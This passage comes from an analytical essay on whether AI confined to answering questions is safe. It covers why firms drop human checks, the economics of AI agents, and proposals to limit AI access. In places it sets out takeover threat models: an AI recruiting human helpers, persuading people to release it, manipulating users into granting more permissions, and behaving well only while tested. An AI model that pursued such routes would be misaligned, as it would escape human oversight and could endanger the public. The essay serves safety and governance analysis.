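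People who hold this view compare an AI without a physical interface to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison, which shows that a person can direct violence without being physically present. But those bosses had built their organisations before they went to prison, and their subordinates already knew and feared them, whereas an AI would have to find its helpers while confined.

Yudkowsky and Soares have a better example in GPT-4o, a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users. When OpenAI withdrew it, many users demanded it back, although it had not tried to recruit them. Signing a petition for a favourite product is a small favour, but it shows that people can become attached to a program they know only through text. In other documented cases, AI systems have got people to turn up at real events.

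In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes a "powerful AI" that has no body but is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It can use every connection available to a person working online. It can give people instructions, order materials, direct experiments, and operate robots or laboratory equipment through a computer. Its owner could run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls these copies a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thinks they would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if they chose to.

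Amodei considers the lack of a body the best possible objection, and he gives two answers. The first is that the AI could take control of existing machines, such as self-driving cars, or speed up the development of robots. This doesn't refute the claim that an AI without a physical interface is harmless, because an AI that controls cars or laboratory equipment has one. The second answer does address the claim: an AI may not need a physical presence to exercise control, since many people already act on behalf of others they have never met. For example, an employee may carry out instructions e-mailed from a head office abroad.

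### Helpers, waiting and untestable claims

Lee doubts that many people would serve an AI loyally for years, but an AI with a large audience could succeed with help from only a tiny fraction of it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI found signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in about 0.15% of its weekly users, which is about a million people based on the report's user numbers. But emotional attachment is very different from obedience, and most of these people would presumably refuse to commit a crime for a chatbot.

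A large audience also makes a plot harder to hide. Suppose an AI openly asks ten million people to join a plot, and one in 100,000 agrees. It gains a hundred helpers, but more than 9.9 million people who didn't agree have read the request and could report it. Helpers who don't know what they are helping with are much less likely to report it, so limits on persuasion are a better defence against an open rebellion than against a plan made up of small, ordinary jobs.

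A stronger objection is that physical work takes time. Amodei accepts that the response time of the physical world may limit the fast-thinking systems he describes. Suppose a project takes ten months, nine of them spent waiting for deliveries, experiments and other people's replies. An AI that thinks a hundred times faster than a person could cut the remaining month to about seven hours, and the project would still take nine months. Better planning might save some of the waiting, but nobody knows how much. Such delays give people time to notice a slow plan that needs new factories, but much less protection against a poisonous dose at the waterworks, which takes one night.

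Another objection is that nobody can test the claim that a superintelligence would find a way to do harm. If engineers block one route, someone can always reply that a more intelligent system would think of another. Armstrong and O'Rourke mention informal role-plays in which one person, playing the oracle, tried to persuade another to release it, and succeeded surprisingly often. But these show only what people can do to one another in a game. The claim that such an AI would be harmless can't be tested either, so it seems unreasonable to be very confident of either view about superintelligence.

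Researchers can test some of the necessary abilities one at a time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, lists deception, persuasion, long-term planning and self-copying among the abilities an AI might need to escape human control. The report found early signs of several in laboratory tests, but judged that no system had them at the level required. It also found that the length of task agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so that judgement may not hold for long. An AI would also need a tendency to use its abilities against people, and enough access to do so. Amodei thinks the tendency is the key question. He criticises predictions that AI will inevitably seek power, and warns that people who don't build AI systems underestimate "how easy it is for clean-sounding stories to end up being wrong". He still thinks that AI might seek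 power.

### Harm, catastrophe and takeover

How much access an AI needs depends on how bad the outcome is. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) sorts accidents with AI by severity and by how hard they are to stop. The mildest category covers accidents that do less economic damage than the level at which the US government treats an event as a national one. The middle category covers great damage that people can contain, perhaps with great difficulty, and the worst is human extinction. For judging the claim that an AI without a physical interface is harmless, it is more useful to separate harm, catastrophe and takeover.

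An AI that can only answer questions could still cause serious harm, such as a poisoned town or a ruined bank, if somebody acts on its answers. Its answers could also be enough to cause a catastrophe on the scale of a country, but only if the person who acts on them already controls something dangerous, such as an army or a well-equipped laboratory, or if a great many people follow the same bad advice at once. With network access and money, the AI could look for such people itself.

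A takeover means gaining control over people that they cannot take back. To do this by force, an AI would need computers that nobody could switch off and a steady supply of money and helpers, and it would have to keep all of them while people fought back. Answers on a screen seem far too little for this, but people might give up control without a fight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes systems that actively undermine human control from a "passive" loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they no longer really make them. Answers alone could lead to that, although it would probably take many years and a very large number of people willing to follow them.

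Vermeer's team at RAND argued in *Scientific American* that an AI could not cause human extinction without control of key physical systems. In the discussion of the LessWrong post *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, one writer replies that the AI would take over first. It could then order some people to make weapons and use them on the rest, and would have no need to hurry. If so, the AI could control those physical systems through people, without any physical interface. But the writer assumes the takeover, which is the hardest step, without explaining how it would happen.

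An AI's access can also grow. Researchers widely doubt that people could confine a much more capable AI indefinitely. Stix and colleagues warn that future systems may manipulate poorly informed users into giving them more tools and permissions. The AI at the waterworks might gain access to the dosing pump without manipulating anyone, just by truthfully pointing out what the town would save by connecting it.

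## The view that competition will connect AI systems to the world

Other towns could also save money by connecting their dosing pumps, and any capable adviser might suggest it. *Tools want to become agents* makes the point more generally. If someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with its owner's resources, those resources include the tool itself, so the best plan may well be to let the tool do the work.

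People who expect AI systems to become widely connected mostly rely on ordinary incentives like these. Vinge had claimed that competition would favour the more dangerous machines, but he said little about how. Gwern makes a more detailed case in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, arguing that agents are worth more to their owners than tools because they act, and that acting also makes them more intelligent. If both claims are right, a company that uses only tools gets worse advice as well as slower advice.

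### What people pay for

Gwern responds to Karnofsky's Google Maps example by arguing that people really want to reach their destination, preferably without driving, rather than to be given a route. Likewise, an investor wants money and can't use even excellent advice about which share to hold for the next few microseconds.

Gwern also doubts that Google Maps is as clear a case as Karnofsky thought. Google earns money from the app's users, constantly tests variations of the app on them to see which they use more, and collects data from drivers who have followed its directions. The whole system therefore acts, observes the result and adjusts. Gwern concludes that it has become an agent, whatever its designers intended.

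AI companies have behaved as if agents were the better product. Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, another online supplement to their book, that the companies build agents because users want them and investors are excited about them. In January 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested that agents might "join the workforce" that year.

A person who approves an AI's decisions can also make them worse. Gwern's example is advanced chess, in which a human and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, the human players mainly picked among moves the program suggested. By about 2007, the humans' mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute little beyond preparing the openings.

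Chess suits machines unusually well because its rules never change and everyone agrees on who has won. In a water system, a manager who knows that the river floods every March may still be able to improve an AI's pumping plan. But if she introduces more errors than she corrects, requiring her approval costs money and makes the water worse, and her role becomes hard to justify to the council.

### Waiting for a signature

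Even a manager who never makes a mistake takes time. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, describes how this limits the speed of the whole job. If a fraction *f* of a job becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*) times faster. The job can't become more than 1 / (1 − *f*) times faster, however large *s* gets, because the rest takes as long as before.

Suppose a task takes 60 minutes, including 6 for a manager to read and approve the result. If an AI does the other 54 minutes of work a hundred times faster, in 0.54 minutes, the task takes 6.54 minutes, and approval takes up 92% of that.

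| Who does the work | Time with approval | Time without approval | Gain in speed from dropping approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 60 minutes | 54 minutes | 1.1 times |
| An AI | 6.54 minutes | 0.54 minutes | 12 times |

Dropping the manager's approval used to make the firm 1.1 times faster and would now make it 12 times faster, although she works as quickly as before. With an AI that worked a thousand times faster than a person, dropping her approval would make the firm about 112 times faster. Improvements in AI therefore increase the pressure to remove the human.

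Gwern applies this to high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within tiny fractions of a second. If a person accounts for half the delay in each decision, then speeding up the program can at most double the speed of the whole system. That limit would be ruinous against rivals whose programs trade without waiting for a person. He thinks this helps explain the losses at Knight Capital, an American trading firm whose software lost enormous sums in 2012 before the staff could stop it.

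Few businesses are like that. Amdahl's law concerns the delay in a single chain of steps, and a firm with many separate tasks can hire more managers to approve them at the same time. One manager can approve 80 of these tasks in an eight-hour day, while one copy of the AI can finish nearly 900. The firm would therefore need about eleven managers for each copy, and for most firms their wages would be a bigger problem than the delay.

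Approving every action gets harder when the AI is an agent working through a long task, because each step depends on the one before. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this "impossible by construction". That seems too strong, since a firm could make its agent wait for approval at each step, but such an agent would be little better than a tool.

### When a check pays for itself

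Six minutes of a manager who costs $50 an hour comes to $5. A firm that cares only about money will keep the check if *pL* > *c*, where *p* is the chance that the check catches an error, *L* is the loss the error would have caused and *c* is the cost of the check. (In a business like trading, *c* would also have to include the cost of the delay.)

If *p* is 1 in 1,000, checking a task on which the firm could lose $1,000 saves it $1 on average, which is less than the $5 the check costs. Checking a task on which it could lose $100,000 saves $100 on average, so the check is worth paying for. The firm breaks even when the possible loss is $5,000.

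Competition therefore doesn't always work against human approval. Say the AI's own work costs 50 cents per task. A firm that has a person check the work must charge at least $5.50, while a rival that doesn't can charge 50 cents. If the check would catch every error, a customer with $1,000 at stake should choose the rival, whose work costs $1.50 on average once losses from errors are included. For a customer with $100,000 at stake, that average rises to $100.50, so the firm that checks is the better choice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends a similar division, in which people approve decisions that are above a set value or affect vulnerable groups, and only monitor the rest.

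A firm that pays only a share *s* of the damage compares its own expected loss, *psL*, with the cost of the check, *c*. On the $100,000 task, it will drop the check once its share falls below 5%, even though the check saves the firm and its victims a combined $95 on average, after the cost of the manager's time.

Bankruptcy has the same effect on very large losses. A firm worth $10 million can't lose more than $10 million, whatever damage it does. If a safety check costs $5 and has a one in ten million chance of preventing a $1 billion disaster, it is worth $100 to society but at most $1 to the firm. So a small firm has little financial reason to prevent the accidents that would hurt other people most.

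Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build this problem into a model of a whole economy. In slightly simplified notation, each firm chooses a budget *B* for checking that minimises

*C*(*B*) + *ℓ*(1 − *τ*)(1 − *v*(*B*))*N*.

Here *C*(*B*) is the cost of checking, *N* is the number of agents, *v*(*B*) is the share of their work that the firm can verify, and *τ* measures how well the agents' aims match their owner's. *ℓ* is what the firm itself pays for the harm done by unverified work, whether through lawsuits, insurance premiums or a damaged reputation. Firms spend more on checking when *ℓ* rises or when they run more agents. As *ℓ* approaches zero, spending on checks falls to the lowest feasible level.

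Firms also check less as their agents improve, which is sensible up to a point. If the AI in the earlier example becomes a hundred times more reliable, the chance of catching an error falls to 1 in 100,000, and a check on the $100,000 task saves only $1 on average. But the firm has to estimate that chance from ordinary work, and a long run of good results is weak evidence of how the AI will behave in unfamiliar situations or when nobody is checking.

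Copies of one AI also share its faults. An error that costs $1,000 doesn't justify a $5 check, but if 10,000 copies make it on the same afternoon, they cost the firm $10 million. A firm that applies the rule to one task at a time will miss this combined loss. Gwern mentions fear of such correlated failures as one thing that might hold agents back.

### Learning by acting

Gwern's second argument is more ambitious because it applies even to people who want only advice. He begins with a short proof that an agent can do at least as well as any tool. The agent can always choose to only answer questions, as a tool would, and it can do better when acting helps. Gwern acknowledges that the proof assumes the agent has had enough experience to learn when acting is unhelpful.

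His more interesting evidence is that a system that chooses its own examples can often learn from far fewer of them. Suppose the waterworks AI wants to find the smallest dose of a clarifying chemical that turns river water clear, to within a thousandth of the possible range. If the doses are tested at random, it needs about a thousand tests. If it can choose each dose, it can test the middle of the range, see which half contains the answer, and repeat with that half. Ten tests are then enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. In simple problems like this, reaching an error of *ε* takes on the order of 1/*ε* random examples, but only log(1/*ε*) chosen ones.

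Gwern finds the same advantage at many levels of machine learning. Neural networks do better when they can control which parts of their input they focus on and how long they compute. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, reached professional level by learning to predict human players' moves, and became superhuman only after playing against itself.

Most of these actions, though, such as picking training examples or playing Go against itself, change nothing outside the program's computer. Only experiments on the world need wider access, and even then a technician could add the chemical and type in the result. The argument is a good reason to let an AI act during training, but a much weaker reason to give it a bank account, and a weaker one still to give it control of a pump.

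Training of this kind makes the connection easier to add later. A model that has practised booking flights on imitation websites is ready to use real ones once someone gives it a log-in. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI's newsletter, describe practice environments, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score, as central to how the leading companies now train their systems. They cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments over the following year.

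One reply to Gwern is that tools and agents will specialise instead of competing. On this view, a language model owes its intelligence mainly to pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Because the data is fixed, the model can take trillions of small learning steps, which would be infeasible if it had to act and wait for a result each time. Teaching it to act then takes comparatively little extra training. One estimate put pretraining at 99.9% of the computation used to train GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. People who hold this view accept that companies will build useful agents. They deny only that the agents' intelligence comes from acting.

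That figure no longer describes the leading models. Developers usually teach models to act through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 3.75% as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, and OpenAI increased its computation for reinforcement learning more than tenfold between o1 and o3.

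The best way to split a fixed amount of computation between pretraining and reinforcement learning also seems to change as budgets grow. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimated that the best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, to about 28% for one with 680 million. Commercial models are far larger, so the exact shares may not apply to them.

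The reply still has some merit. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues that reinforcement learning gets little out of the computation it uses, and Gwern himself calls it a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch. But Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* points out that reinforcement learning has let models do tasks that no amount of extra thinking time had made possible. Pretraining probably supplies most of what a model knows, and reinforcement learning adds abilities that the knowledge alone didn't provide.

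Even if the reply were entirely right, it would do little to support the claim that access can be kept limited. If an agent is a predictor with a small addition, anyone who has a good predictor can easily make an agent. Tallinn's simple loop around an oracle is the extreme case. Specialisation would help mainly by letting owners keep the most capable system as an adviser while simpler, more predictable ones act, an option they might not otherwise have.

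### RAND's two economies

How much would a country give up by staying with tools? Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, a report for RAND, compares two imaginary economies. In the tool economy, AI makes human researchers more productive but never works by itself. In the agent economy, AI systems do whole jobs, including research, and can multiply. Output in the two economies is

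- with tools: *Y* = *K*^*α*(*AL*)^(1−*α*)
- with agents: *Y* = *K*^*α*[*A*(*L* + *ωN*)]^(1−*α*)

where *K* is physical capital, *L* is the number of human workers, *A* is the level of technology and *α* is 0.35. The agent economy has *N* agents as well, each doing the work of *ω* people. Research raises *A* in both, but new ideas become harder to find as knowledge accumulates.

Nobody knows the right values for many of the model's inputs, so Sytsma ran it 1,000 times for the years 2025 to 2045, each time drawing the uncertain values at random from wide ranges. For example, the number of people whose work one agent could do ranged from one to ten.

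| Economy | Mean growth per year | Median growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Tools only | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Agents | 5.8% | 4.6% |

The agent economy grew faster than the tool economy by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, with a median gap of 2.6 points. By 2045 it was 3.55 times as large on average, according to the detailed results, though Sytsma elsewhere says "three times" and "nearly four times". A few runs with explosive growth account for much of that average. After twenty years of growth at the two median rates, the agent economy would be only about 1.65 times as large, which is still an enormous amount of output for a government to give up.

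The tool economy did better in about 2% of runs, usually by very little. This happened when agents were inefficient and short of computing power.

The model is poor evidence that agents would make a country richer, because that result follows from its assumptions. Sytsma assumes that the number of people limits growth in the tool economy and that agents remove this limit, and so calls the direction of the result unsurprising. The size of the gain depends most on how many agents a given amount of computing power can run. Sytsma calls this figure highly speculative and varies it a thousandfold. Sytsma also assumes that the agents are safe and that the economy adapts to them without friction. The results are best read as a rough measure of how tempting it would be to use agents.

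Sytsma also asks what would justify resisting it. The tool economy would have to offer other benefits, such as safety, worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times a year's GDP, depending on how much a country dislikes risk. Sytsma notes that this is small compared with a real chance of human extinction. But delay is also expensive in the model, since bringing forward by one year the date at which agents can start to multiply is worth about 60% of a year's GDP.

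These two economies differ in more than their access to machines. Sytsma's model counts agents that do research at a desk, so a country could in principle allow millions of them and still keep AI away from its pumps. Growth took off in runs where agents came to make up at least 90% of researchers, and rose only slightly where they stayed below a quarter. Much of the economic gain therefore seems to come from research, which needs less control of machinery than manufacturing does, although many experiments need some. The same result weakens the case for a compromise, because a country that admitted a few agents would gain little and still have most of its incentive to admit more.

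### After the night shift has gone

A town might connect the AI to its plant, planning to disconnect it if anything goes wrong. Disconnecting it is easy in the first week, when the night shift still works there. Five years after the council has abolished the night shift, the town would have to recruit, train and pay new operators, and find a way to run the plant until they were ready. If the neighbouring towns have done the same, there may be hardly any experienced operators left to hire.

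Dependence also gives people reasons to oppose disconnecting the AI. Householders whose bills have fallen, the council's finance officer and the company that supplies the AI would all lose something if the town disconnected it, so they have reason to argue that the danger is exaggerated. The claim that "we can always unplug it" doesn't specify who "we" are or how they would agree. They would probably agree quickly after a poisoning, but if an expert warned of a 1% risk, they could much more easily put off the decision until next year's budget.

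Engineers give important systems spare computers and backup power so that no single failure can stop them. These backups also make the systems harder to switch off deliberately, and a half-hearted attempt will often fail.

The people who could check the AI also become scarcer. Experts learn their trade by doing routine work first, so a firm that automates the routine work stops producing experts. The experts who remain correct the AI's mistakes, and their corrections become training data for the system that replaces them. For these reasons, Catalini and colleagues call reliance on human checking "dynamically unstable". They warn that a second AI used as the checker may share the first one's blind spots and give false confidence.

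Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in the conference paper *Position*, extend the worry from single workplaces to the economy, culture and the state. They call the danger gradual disempowerment. Institutions have generally had to take some notice of people because they needed people's work, taxes or consent. As AI takes over more of the work and the thinking, that need weakens, and people lose influence without any AI having seized power. Limits on AI's access could disappear without anyone deciding to abandon them, because each connection would make sense to the people who made it. By the end, people who wanted to reverse those connections might no longer be able to.

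*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such accounts take uninterrupted technological progress for granted. A serious accident, a collapse in investment or a public revolt could interrupt progress, which would give people a chance to disconnect AI systems before becoming too dependent on them. An interruption would help less if it came late.

A town can also pay to keep its independence. If operators run the plant by hand one night a month, they stay in practice and the council finds out whether it can still manage. Catalini and colleagues recommend simulated practice for similar reasons. But such drills cost money every year and show no benefit until they are needed, so they are easy to cut when a council is short of funds.

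### From pressure to inevitability

*AGI isn’t just a technology* endorses Gwern's arguments and concludes that agency in advanced AI "seems inevitable". Gwern makes the weaker claim that laws, unusual circumstances and fear of rare disasters "may slow or stop" the adoption of agents, but that "the pressure will always be there".

Whether constant pressure makes connection inevitable depends on how many owners have to resist it. The calculation that counted against secret conspiracies also counts against restraint, if restraint fails as soon as one owner gives in. Suppose 100 owners each have a 1% chance per year of connecting their AI, independently of one another. Each owner has about a 90% chance of holding out for ten years, but the chance that all of them do is about 1 in 23,000.

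On those figures, somebody will almost certainly connect an AI, though any given waterworks is unlikely to. Many local accidents can therefore be prevented despite competitive pressure, but keeping every system disconnected would be very hard.

The 1% would not stay fixed either. It could rise when owners heard that a neighbour's bills had fallen, or drop when they heard that a neighbour had been poisoned. A law or a change in insurers' terms could lower it for all 100 owners at once, so it matters whether the pressure comes from the technology or from the rivalry. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence that much of the pressure comes from rivalry. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the game would end. Their unsafe choices depended heavily on how the opponent played,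 on habits formed early in the game and on fear of falling behind, and a taste for risk alone could not explain them. A game between volunteers is weak evidence about companies, and weaker still about rival states, but it suggests that reducing the rivalry would reduce the danger.

Catalini and colleagues likewise describe the bad outcome in their model as "not inevitable", and they put much of their hope in making firms pay for the harm they cause. In the waterworks example, if a poisoned town would cost $100 million, a $5 check is worth keeping even when it has only a 1 in 20 million chance of catching the fatal dose, provided that the manager still reads the figure before she approves it. An operator that has to pay for the damage should therefore keep her on, but one whose contract leaves householders to bear the loss would save $5 by dropping the check.

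## The view that access can be kept limited

People may still connect AI systems carefully despite strong pressure to connect them. Airlines have always been under pressure to save money, and they still service their engines. The fullest argument that people can handle AI with similar care is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to change a great deal, but over decades. They think people can stay in control by adapting methods that worked for earlier technologies.

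### Limits outside the machine

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, and split the fear of superintelligence into two steps: more capable AI systems gain more power, and more powerful systems then escape human control. People who hold this fear usually doubt that anyone can block the first step, so they concentrate on giving powerful systems the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will probably keep rising indefinitely, but they want to stop it from turning into power.

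One of their methods is least privilege, a rule from computer security that gives each user or program only the access its task requires. The waterworks AI could read the sensors but have no log-in for the town's bank account. The town could also fit a dosing pump too small to deliver a poisonous amount of chlorine. The pump would have the same limit even if the AI rewrote its own code and became a thousand times more capable. In a guide to the essay, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that many limits on AI's power are "external to those systems", so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design.

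The small pump is an unusually good limit because it works even if nobody is paying attention, though it wouldn't stop the AI from adding too little chlorine. A spending limit or a licence works only while people enforce it, and a very capable AI might talk them out of it. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't become much better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. Even if they are right, an AI could offer people something they want, such as lower water bills.

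They have little confidence in requiring human approval for every action. They argue that in most cases the human ends up approving actions without properly checking them, or the system loses out to a less careful competitor's, which is close to Gwern's view. They prefer audits, monitoring and automatic cut-outs, such as the trading halts that American regulators introduced after share prices briefly collapsed in the Flash Crash of 2010.

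### Why the waterworks would be late

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the spread of a technology into four stages:

- **Invention:** researchers develop a new method, such as the large language model.
- **Innovation:** companies turn the method into products.
- **Adoption:** a person or organisation decides to use a product.
- **Diffusion:** use spreads through society, and firms, laws and habits change to suit it.

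AI does good or harm mostly once people use it, so a sudden advance in invention should still leave time to respond. Electric generators were widespread for decades before they made factories much more productive, because owners had to rearrange whole factories around production lines and find new ways to train and manage workers. The gains hardly showed in the statistics for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison's first central power station.

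Safety concerns slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier collected about fifty uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most of these systems used decades-old statistical techniques, because complex models are hard to test for every situation in which they might be used. For example, a tool from the medical software company Epic seemed good at predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, and a warning based on that is little help to the doctor.

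Learning from experience is also slower where mistakes are dangerous. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could expand driving on real roads only as far as safety allowed.

These examples are better evidence of a long delay than of a lasting limit. The hospitals discovered the sepsis tool's faults after installing it, and self-driving cars eventually got onto the roads. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect AI to spread through most of the economy. They defend a version of the limited-access claim in which access widens slowly enough for people to notice and correct mistakes.

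Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI systems to earn their access by doing well at less important decisions before anyone lets them make important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. This process should weed out systems that take orders too literally, but it is much less reliable against a system that behaves well only while people are testing it. Such a system could advise the waterworks faultlessly for five years, and that record would make the council want to connect it to the pump. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception. They regard it as "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one", because developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI systems to help catch it.

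### Nuclear power and nuclear weapons

Companies have often competed by neglecting safety, as American steamboat operators and meatpackers did in the nineteenth century. Narayanan and Kapoor say these companies did so because other people bore the consequences, and that such races end once regulation makes companies bear them. They think self-driving cars show that careful companies can win. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

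A handful of companies is a small sample, and Narayanan and Kapoor give a counterexample themselves. Competition from TikTok pushed other social media companies to rely more on recommendation algorithms, and regulators were slow to act. Investigators can usually find out why a car crashed, but researchers still disagree about what social media has done to its users. The cause of a poisoned town would be easier to trace, as with a car crash. If operators gradually forgot how to run the plant, the harm would be harder to establish, as with social media, and regulation would probably come late.

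When discussing competition between countries, Narayanan and Kapoor compare civilian AI to nuclear power. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons, but not nuclear power stations. The harm from a badly run power station falls mainly on the people nearby, and public opposition held the industry back in many countries. If careless use of AI also does most of its damage at home, a government has no obvious reason to copy a rival's carelessness.

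This seems right for the waterworks, since no country becomes safer or stronger by lowering its standards for chlorine pumps to match a neighbour's. It is less convincing for software that can spread. A damaged reactor can send fallout across a border, but software can also make copies of itself in another country. Narayanan and Kapoor treat an AI that escapes and copies itself as a separate danger, and they consider such a catastrophe speculative.

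Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of the analogy, saying it needs its own analysis. This is a large exception, because the same model can often do civilian and military work. A model that finds flaws in a town's software for its engineers can also find them for an attacker, whereas an army can't use a power station as a weapon. They admit that a government in a great-power conflict might tolerate accidents at home to help its AI industry win abroad. In 2025 they saw a race to develop models but no matching rush to use them haphazardly.

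### Stopping short of autonomous general systems

Other writers want to prevent certain kinds of AI from being built or used. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), wants governments to block systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. *The Hopium Wars* (2024), an essay by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, proposes that countries allow only AI that people can control. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors would make the AI itself less like an agent, in a design they call the Scientist AI (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, 2025).

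| Proposal | What people would withhold | Who would withhold it | What they would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | Computing power above a cap, and permission to combine the three properties | Governments, with help from chip makers | Some speed in finding cures |
| *The Hopium Wars* | Approval for any AI that its makers can't show to be controllable | National regulators | Artificial general intelligence, perhaps for decades |
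| Bengio and colleagues | Goals, and any output except probabilities | The system's designers | An AI that carries out tasks itself |

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do nearly all intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Aguirre and Tegmark call the AI they would allow "tool AI", a term they use more broadly than Karnofsky did. Their tools can have physical interfaces and include self-driving cars, and Tegmark counts today's military AI as well. Aguirre would accept an AI that drives a car because it can do little else, and an oracle with broad knowledge because it can't act on its own. Both think such tools could deliver nearly everything people want from AI, so they would expect people to give up less by relying on tools than in RAND's model of a tool economy.

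Aguirre would start by capping the computation used to train a model at 10²⁷ operations, more than anyone had used when he wrote, and the speed of a running system at 10²⁰ operations per second. The second limit is generous, since it would allow a million human-level workers to work together as one system if each needs 10¹⁴ operations per second, which is Karnofsky's figure.

The caps would also weaken with time. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed to recognise images at a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. After five years at that rate, 10²⁷ operations would achieve what once took nearly 10²⁹, because 2.5⁵ is about 98. He concedes that a cap might not stay useful for long if the most capable systems improve at a similar pace, and he hopes mainly to gain time.

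His plan for legal liability would affect companies more directly. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would have to pay for any harm, even if nobody could show that they had been careless. A company could avoid this strict rule by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive, or that it was safe and controllable enough. In some cases executives would face criminal charges. That could influence even a small firm with little to lose from a disaster, because its executives could still go to prison if it went bankrupt. But Aguirre admits that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that can't easily be made autonomous. His exemption for passive systems is therefore vulnerable to Tallinn's trivial program, which repeatedly queries an oracle about what to do next.

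In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark wants regulators to treat AGI like a new drug, which its maker must show to be safe before anyone may sell it. He wants the evidence to include numbers like those for jet engines, which he notes fail less than once in a million hours. Nobody yet knows how to calculate a comparable figure for AGI, so his standard would amount to an indefinite ban.

Tegmark thinks the United States and China would each adopt such a standard out of self-interest. He calls the contest to build AGI a "suicide race", because both countries lose if either one builds a system that nobody can control. Once both had adopted the standard, they could pressure everyone else to follow.

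Whether a government agrees depends on how likely it thinks a disaster is. Suppose it believes that losing control would be ten times as bad as winning would be good. If its rival holds back, racing is worthwhile only if the government has more than about a 91% chance of keeping control. A government that shares Tegmark's pessimism would stay out even without a treaty, while one that put its chance of keeping control at 95% would race. A government that expected its rival to race anyway might accept much worse odds, because holding back would no longer prevent the disaster.

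### An AI that only predicts

Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous agent needs three things: intelligence, goals and the ability to act in the world. Their proposed Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals and very little ability to act. Someone could ask it how likely a given chlorine dose is to make people ill, and it would return a probability. They say removing either goals or the ability to act should be enough, but they restrict both in case one safeguard fails.

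*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest version of the design. Training never rewards the predictor for what happens after people read its predictions, which removes the incentive that led the AI in the earlier example to help ruin a bank. When several different forecasts would each come true if published, separate code chooses between them by rules that people can inspect. That code also withholds an answer if giving it would raise the predicted odds of harm too much.

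Bengio and colleagues prove an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

If all possible predictors are grouped by training score, *R* is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. *C* measures how much training could increase that share by accident. For illustration, if *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that *R* should be tiny because serious harm would require many wrong answers that fit together, and that *C* should be small because training doesn't reward causing harm. The guarantee depends on both arguments.

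The proof also doesn't cover people misusing the predictor, the predictor's unintentional errors, or agents that someone builds on top of it. Such agents matter most for limiting access. Bengio and colleagues accept in the 2025 paper that a user could turn the Scientist AI into an agent with a loop like Tallinn's. They propose using another copy of the Scientist AI to block dangerous requests, but say that laws and treaties are needed too.

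Some of the pressure to build agents comes from inside the project. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio works on the Scientist AI, lists agentic extensions among LawZero's current research. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that the pressure to automate work was "irresistible". If he is right, the Scientist AI is more likely to end up as a safety check inside agents than as a replacement for them, and the people who run those agents will decide how much access the agents get.

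### Hardening the world

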